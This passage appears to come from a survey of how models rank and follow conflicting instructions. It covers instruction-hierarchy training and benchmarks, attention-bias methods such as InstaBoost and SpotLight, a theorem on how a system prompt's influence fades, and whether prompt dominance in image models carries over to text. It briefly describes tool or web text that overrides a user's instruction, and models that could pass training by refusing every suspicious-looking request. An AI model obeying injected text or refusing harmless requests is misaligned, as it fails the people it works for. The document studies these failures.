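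These results show a prior over constraints, which a hierarchy has to override whenever the higher-ranked constraint is the harder one.

### Training and newer tests

Training can make a model follow the ranking more reliably. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with rules that a program can check, and used another model to write lower-ranked messages that conflicted with those rules. A model could pass such tasks by refusing every request that looks suspicious. Our assistant, for example, could refuse any message containing the word "table". The training therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure.

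In OpenAI's own conflict tests, training raised the model's score from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, and from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions did. The score stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted. Training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

Models still differ widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, and overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Compliance averaged 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message, but 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user. An example of the second kind is a fetched web page that contains an instruction to use a table when our user asked for plain text. Models that did well on one kind of conflict didn't always do well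 on the other.

Automatic judges can also get the priority of instructions wrong. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models tend to favor answers that follow the user and break the system prompt. On examples from an earlier hierarchy test, most of them did worse than random guessing. If developers train a model with such a judge, they could reward the answer with the table and teach the model the wrong priority.

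### Instructions and context as competing rules

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of how a model can fail to follow an instruction. It treats each step of generation as applying rules of the form "if these facts hold, add this fact". Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the prompt. Attention determines how much each applicable rule contributes, so the instruction fails when competing rules outweigh the instruction's rules.

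The remedy that follows is to add a constant $B$ to the raw attention scores of the instruction's tokens. Because softmax takes exponentials, this multiplies their weight relative to everything else by $e^B$. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, and all of them start with equal scores, then

$$\text{instruction's share} = \frac{m e^B}{m e^B + k}.$$

In the phone example, let the plain-text rule be the only instruction rule. It competes with four others, from the user's requests for a table, the price, the weight and the battery life:

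| $B$ | $e^B$ | Share of the plain-text rule | Share of each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% | 15% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 65% | 9% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 83% | 4% |

The bias weakens the useful details as much as the request for a table. Suppose a detail needs a share of at least 5% to affect the answer. With $B = 2$, the model still covers battery life, but with $B = 3$ it may follow the plain-text format perfectly and leave battery life out. Too strong a bias would make the instruction dominant instead, so that it suppresses the task.

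The theory also predicts that the competing content must become stronger by a factor of $(m e^B + k)/(m + k)$ to override the instruction. Here that factor is 1.3 for $B = 1$ and 2.3 for $B = 2$. It is smaller than $e^B$ because most of the applicable rules are competing ones.

A real transformer is far less tidy than this, but in a small model trained on logic problems, a larger bias did make the rules harder to disrupt. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. The researchers' method, InstaBoost, applies one constant bias throughout a model. With Llama 3 8B, it matched or beat the alternatives on 15 tasks, including adopting an emotion or a persona.

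Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, use a bias that depends on need. Their method, SpotLight, acts only if the instructions receive less than a target share of attention, usually 10%, and then adds

$$B = \ln \frac{\text{target share}}{\text{current share}}.$$

If the instructions get 2% of the attention, the bias is ln 5, or 1.6, and their share rises to about 9%. SpotLight improved all seven models on IFEval, the standard instruction-following test. The share of prompts in which Llama 3.1 70B followed every instruction rose from 45% to 54%. In one example with an extreme target, the output became incoherent.

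The two teams disagree about which kind of bias is safer. Venkateswaran and Contractor argue that a fixed bias can add too much attention when the instruction already gets enough. Guardieiro and colleagues reply that enforcing a target can leave too little attention for the user's content, and they report that SpotLight produces less relevant answers. The gains show that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it, but not that low attention caused the original failures.

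### How a prompt's influence fades

A rule can also lose influence because the text gets longer, even if nothing contradicts it. If attention were spread evenly, a 50-token system prompt would get half of it after 50 more tokens and 5% after 950.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved in October 2026 that such fading eventually happens under certain conditions. To isolate the prompt's own influence, the theorem compares two prompts followed by exactly the same text. One might require plain text and the other allow tables. Let $\delta_L(t)$ be the difference between the model's internal states in its last layer after $t$ tokens of that shared text. Then

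$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L \, \frac{P \, (L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t},$$

where $P$ is the length of the longer prompt, $L$ is the number of layers and $C_L$ is a constant for the network. The division by $t$ reflects the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm appears because later tokens absorb some information from the prompt and pass it on, which slows the fading.

The proof covers transformers that use softmax attention and normalise the input of each block, as most current language models do. It requires the raw attention scores to be bounded, which follows from the normalisation. It also requires the activations to stay away from zero before normalisation, which Xiang checked on the texts measured but didn't prove for all texts.

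The theorem has almost no bearing on prompts of realistic length. Its bound becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest raw attention scores. In layers 1 to 3 of a small trained model, Pythia 160M, the typical gap was 17 to 18. Since $e^{17}$ is about 24 million, the bound for a 50-token prompt would become informative only after well over a billion tokens of text.

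Xiang's measurements are more useful in practice. Beyond the first layers of trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$, measured over at most about 2,000 tokens. Ten times as much text made it 3.5 to 5 times smaller. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks of the same design, so training seems to speed up the decline.

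Xiang also tried to offset the fading with an attention bias that grows with the length of the text. With this bias, models followed instructions better but began to repeat them in their answers. In conversations with several turns, a constant bias of the same average size worked just as well.

The theorem holds the text fixed, but in a real conversation the prompt also shapes the text. If our assistant has already given ten answers in plain text, those answers probably encourage an eleventh, even if the system prompt has little direct influence left. An early mistake could also encourage more mistakes. If the assistant wrongly gives the user a table in its third answer, that table becomes part of the context, and the assistant might then produce more tables without being asked. It would seem to have forgotten the system prompt, although the tables began when it failed to give the system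 prompt priority over the user's request.

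## Does dominance in one setting predict failure to follow a specification in another?

When an image model leaves out the coaster, or a shopping assistant writes a table that its developer ruled out, the model follows one request at the expense of another. There is little direct evidence that the first failure predicts the second, and whether it does depends on what "predict" means.

### Three meanings of "predict"

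Someone who says that dominance predicts failures to follow a specification could be making any of these claims:

- Models that are prone to dominance also do badly on layered instructions. To test this, researchers need both scores for the same models, and for a lot of them. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, it would take about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.
- A concept or instruction that dominates in one task also dominates in another. One model is enough to test this, but it takes many concepts. For instance, does "Neuschwanstein" push out other conditions in written answers as well as in pictures?
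- The same measurable skew in the training data causes both failures. Showing this takes an experiment that changes only the skew and then measures both failures.

Weak models may fail both to resist dominance and to respect priorities simply because they are weak. If each skill has a correlation of 0.7 with general ability and nothing else connects them, they will still have a correlation of 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) with each other. Comparisons of models therefore have to adjust for general ability.

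### Why a link seems plausible

Image and language models both reproduce common patterns that conflict with the conditions in a prompt. Image models draw iced coke in a glass when prompted to put it in a tea cup, and language models give the usual answer to a riddle whose wording has changed.

The same thing happens in robots. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen et al., 2026) studied world action models, which control a robot by predicting both video and movements. In one test, the robot received a new instruction in a simulated scene familiar from training. One model, OpenWAM, carried out the new instruction in 5.1% of trials and the task it had been trained on there in 80.9%.

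To find out why, the researchers compared the network's activations at two objects, A and B. Let $d_A$ be the activations at A minus those at B when the instruction names A, and $d_B$ the same difference when it names B. Then

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A + d_B), \qquad I = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_A - d_B).$$

$I$ is the part that changes with the instruction, and $U$ is the part that stays the same, including any habit of reaching for one of the objects. In one layer of OpenWAM, $U$ was almost eight times as large as $I$. On pick-up tasks, amplifying $I$ at the named object raised success from 3.8% to 53.0%, and moving the habitual signal to that object instead raised it to 50.8%. The instruction evidently affected the network, but too weakly to overcome the habit. $U$ also reflects how different the two objects look, so it isn't a pure measure of habit.

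Image models can also favour a reference picture over the instructions that come with it. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) gave image models reference pictures along with visual instructions, such as an arrow showing the direction of the light. The models tended to follow the arrow less well when the reference picture already had striking light, such as neon. This compares different tasks, though, so those with neon may have been harder in other ways.

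Finally, success on whole prompts falls steeply as requirements are added, as Kamath and colleagues found for images and Vasileva for text.

### Why the resemblance may mislead

Even independent errors add up as a prompt gets longer, so an image model that miscounts flamingos and a language model that miscounts words can show similar declines in accuracy for unrelated reasons. A steep decline in both is not evidence of a shared cause.

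Image models also fail for reasons that have little to do with competing requests. In GenOlympiad, an image model more than doubled its score when a language model rewrote the prompts. If the original failures came from not working out what a prompt implied, they are weak evidence of whether a language model will follow its developer's rules. The form of a request can matter too. Oshima and colleagues found that, for image models that understand arrows and boxes, drawing a constraint often worked better than describing it, and a moderately detailed description worked better than an exhaustive one.

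The most serious problem is that respecting priorities is a separate skill, which tests of objects and attributes don't measure. The prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" doesn't rank the castle above the coaster, so a model can't get the ranking wrong. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for ranked instructions, reports that language models have major difficulty recognising which instruction has priority. Tests of single constraints don't reveal this weakness. The models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested met nearly every constraint on its own, but differed widely in how often they followed the system message when instructions conflicted.

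Following an instruction and doing the task can interfere with each other. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models sometimes fail a task they had solved, merely because the prompt states a constraint that their earlier answer already met. According to the paper, existing benchmarks don't fully capture this weakness.

### Do the same models fail in both media?

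A brief literature search found no study that reports the correlation between how well models follow image prompts and how well they follow text instructions. It also found none that measures both dominance in images and obedience to layered instructions in the same models.

The closest data come from unified models, which produce both text and images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, asked such models the same questions in two forms. In the part on instruction following, the model received a picture and an instruction to change it. It either described the result in words or drew it. Some of the scores are far apart:

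| Model | Right in text | Right in images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| Bagel | 59.2% | 75.7% |
| Emu3.5 | 76.9% | 35.7% |
| Show-o2 | 70.2% | 33.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 9.6% | 55.6% |

The correlation between the published scores across all 11 unified models is about 0.2, but it falls to −0.15 without GPT-Image-1, the best model in both media, and rises to 0.41 without OmniGen2. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.7, which is compatible with a strong link or none. The questions also involved a single instruction for editing a picture, with no ranking, and the scores count all errors, not just those caused by dominance.

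### Is there a general ability to follow instructions?

If all instruction following depended on one general ability, a failure in one setting would better predict failures in others. Researchers look for such abilities with factor analysis, which checks whether a few hidden variables can explain the correlations among many test scores.

Factor analyses of language models usually find a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac in which the figure was 65.6%. But this factor reflects general capability, and a strong model may do well on most tests without a distinct skill at following instructions.

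In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), the instruction-following test IFEval loaded only moderately on the general factor. Its loading was 0.59, so the factor explained about a third of the variation in IFEval scores (0.59²). The paper also reports negative correlations between IFEval and two reasoning tests, GPQA and MuSR. Instruction following therefore seems partly separate from general ability, but one test can't show whether it is a single skill or several.

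Comparisons between instruction tests suggest that following instructions depends on several abilities rather than one. *When Instructions Multiply* compared three models with similar IFEval scores and found substantial differences when they had to follow many instructions at once. *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models* (2024) compared IFEval scores with how well models followed a set order of priority among sources of knowledge. The two were imperfectly correlated, though the comparison covered only four models, two of them versions of the same model.

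In Yeo and Kim's system-message tests, the ranking of the Qwen models reversed when the user asked the models to ignore the rules.

None of these studies includes image generation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), a factor analysis of 60 models and 44 tasks, leaves tests with images to future work. So no direct evidence supports the claim that models prone to dominance also rank low on following layered instructions. If a correlation were found, general ability would be the first explanation to rule out.

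### When two constraints agree within a model but not across models

Even within text, it matters whether the comparison is between models or between answers. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, asked seven language models to write marketing emails, reviews and similar texts with up to 20 constraints at a time. Two of the constraints were to use two or three paragraphs in total and to keep each paragraph to between two and four sentences:

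| Model | Few paragraphs | Short paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 94.5% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.8% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 87.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.2% | 90.6% |

The best model on one constraint is the worst on the other, and the correlation across the seven models is −0.74, which suggests that a model that is bad at one will be good at the other. But among the answers from Qwen3 8B, the correlation is +0.78. An answer that met one constraint usually met the other too, so knowing that it failed one helps to predict whether it failed the other.

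Both results have ordinary explanations. Fitting the same content into fewer paragraphs makes each one longer, which would produce the trade-off between models. The positive correlation may partly come from the checking program, which counts every line break as the start of a new paragraph. An email with its greeting and sign-off on separate lines could then have too many paragraphs, some of them too short.

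The relationship between two constraints can also depend on the model. Success at starting the text with a special marker and success at answering in JSON had a correlation of −0.53 for Qwen3 8B and +0.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using given keywords conflicted more consistently with reaching a target level of readability, with correlations around −0.3 in several models.

Purpura and colleagues conclude that compliance is not a single capability. Most pairs of constraints were only weakly correlated, at least for the two Llama models, where only 12 of 210 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.2 in either direction. This agrees with Vasileva, who found that most pairs were nearly independent. However, the scoring was lenient, since meeting half of a constraint counted as a pass, and all seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

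### Does the same concept win in both media?

Dominance could still carry over from one task to another within a single model, and some evidence from text tasks supports this. When Vasileva's prompts contained contradictory constraints, models kept whichever one they met more often when it was given alone, so performance in one setting predicted dominance in the other.

The evidence on text and images concerns facts rather than dominance. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught three unified models 350 invented facts through pictures alone. For example, the prompt "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey" was paired with a picture of a jersey numbered 10, but the text never mentioned the number. They then asked the models to state each fact in words.

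The models often drew facts that they couldn't state. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but gave none of them in text. Across all seven kinds of fact, the three models averaged 31% to 61% correct in pictures and 9% to 20% in written answers, where guessing would give 16%.

Next, the researchers added written questions and answers about half of the invented things, and tested the models on the other half. A further version of the training also included answers in which the model drew the thing and then reasoned from its picture. To measure whether the same facts were right in both media, they calculated

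$$\Delta = P(\text{right in text} \mid \text{right in image}) - P(\text{right in text} \mid \text{wrong in image}).$$

| Model and added training | Right in text if image right | Right in text if image wrong | $\Delta$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, written answers | 23.9% | 12.4% | +11.5 |
| BAGEL, answers with drawing | 32.6% | 11.6% | +21.0 |
| GLM-Omni, written answers | 6.9% | 18.2% | −11.3 |
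| GLM-Omni, answers with drawing | 31.3% | 23.2% | +8.1 |
| SenseNova-U1, written answers | 46.4% | 5.1% | +41.3 |
| SenseNova-U1, answers with drawing | 44.0% | 8.0% | +36.0 |

GLM-Omni's association changed sign under a different form of training, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Its final value is also uncertain, because the percentages correspond to 25 right answers out of 80 and 22 out of 95, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

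SenseNova-U1's association is much too large to be chance, but part of it may come from differences between kinds of fact. After training on written answers, the model answered all the questions about size correctly and none about the stripes on flags. It had also drawn nearly all the sizes correctly and none of the stripes. If some kinds of fact are easy in both media and others are hard in both, $\Delta$ will be positive even if, within each kind, drawing a fact correctly doesn't predict a correct written answer.

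Wang and colleagues' scores show an even weaker association for instructions. If success in text and success in images were independent within each model, the 11 models would have answered an average of 35.4% of the instruction questions correctly in both forms. The actual average was 37.8%.

### Shared concepts, separate knowledge

A concept might dominate both text and images for the same reason if the model represents it the same way when generating each. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested for such shared representations in three unified models that generate text and images token by token.

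One study took 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two sentences, and added the resulting vector to the activations while the model generated an image. It also did the reverse, using pairs of images to change text. In a model called UniAR, text vectors had 84% as much effect on images as image vectors did, and image vectors had 74% as much effect on text as text vectors did. A vector for formal language made people in pictures dress more formally.

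So at least some broad properties have a shared representation, though vectors for left and right mostly failed. Because the researchers strengthened one concept at a time, the results don't show which of two requested concepts would dominate the output.

More specific knowledge seems to carry over less. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three other unified models to replace one object with another, such as a microwave oven with a rice cooker. Training a model to make these swaps when describing pictures hardly changed its drawings, and training it to make them when drawing hardly changed its descriptions. They used only about 100 facts and held back a fifth of them for testing, so the estimates are rough.

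This makes it risky to assume that a concept which dominates pictures also dominates written answers. A unified model may use one representation of happiness for both media and still have separate associations with a particular castle for each medium. None of these studies tested the claim directly by giving a model two competing concepts in both media.

### Does attention to an instruction predict success?

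A warning sign that worked in every setting would make prediction easier, even without a general ability. Attention is the obvious candidate because it affects how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output.

Ji and colleagues tested this in OpenWAM, where words influence the picture through cross-attention, as in Stable Diffusion. They measured the share of attention that went to an instruction's distinctive words, meaning those that appeared in no other instruction for the same scene. If the alternatives were "press the green button" and "press the blue button", these would be "green" and "blue". They compared this share with how often the robot carried out each instruction.

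The correlation was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.21. The test covered 24 instructions in 12 scenes, each with two versions of the model, so it can't rule out a modest relationship. It also averaged over every layer and attention head, which could hide an effect in a few of them. But better understanding doesn't require more attention. After long training on scenes where only the instruction identified the right object, OpenWAM gave the distinctive words about 21% less attention than before, while its activations revealed the right object more clearly.

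Those activations predicted success somewhat better. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the named object from them. The odds of success tripled with each one-standard-deviation increase in the classifiers' accuracy, but the confidence interval was very wide, from barely any increase to more than eightfold.

Attention was a better predictor of failure in other systems. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that when reasoning makes a language model worse at following constraints, the model generally attends less to the constraint's words while answering. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, attention early in denoising predicted fairly well which concepts would go missing. Low attention may therefore be a useful sign of failure in a particular model, but it doesn't seem to work in every model.

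### Does the same data skew cause both failures?

Researchers have produced failures in each medium by changing training data, but they changed different things. Jeong and Lee made pictures of a castle more alike, the piano and submarine experiment changed the number of pictures of each, and the work on knowledge overshadowing changed the ratio of common to rare statements. Only the last two skewed the data in the same way, but they used separate models and neither tested layered instructions.

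The robot experiments suggest that it also matters whether the model needs the instruction at all. Ji and colleagues trained real robots on recordings in which red, green and blue buttons were on the table, but the instruction was always to press the red one. When told to press green or blue, OpenWAM failed all ten trials. It succeeded in all ten after extra training to locate the named button in the picture, which included no recordings of a robot pressing green or blue.

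A similar remedy works for layered instructions. Training GPT-5-Mini on examples where developer and user instructions conflict made it better at following the developer's. In both cases, the right answer in the new examples depended on the input the model had been neglecting.

This suggests a looser version of the claim, that models learn to ignore any input that rarely changes the right output during training. It would apply to the robot that ignores "green", the language model that ignores "singer", and perhaps the assistant that ignores its developer. It fits the castle example less well, because a coaster changes the picture whenever it appears.

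Although these settings share a principle, their skews are different quantities: the similarity of castle pictures, the ratio of common to rare statements, and the predictability of a robot's task. No known conversion between them would let a developer measure one and predict the others. Li and colleagues controlled every fact their models learned, so they could have tested the effect of skew in both media at once, but they deliberately kept the possible answers about equally common.
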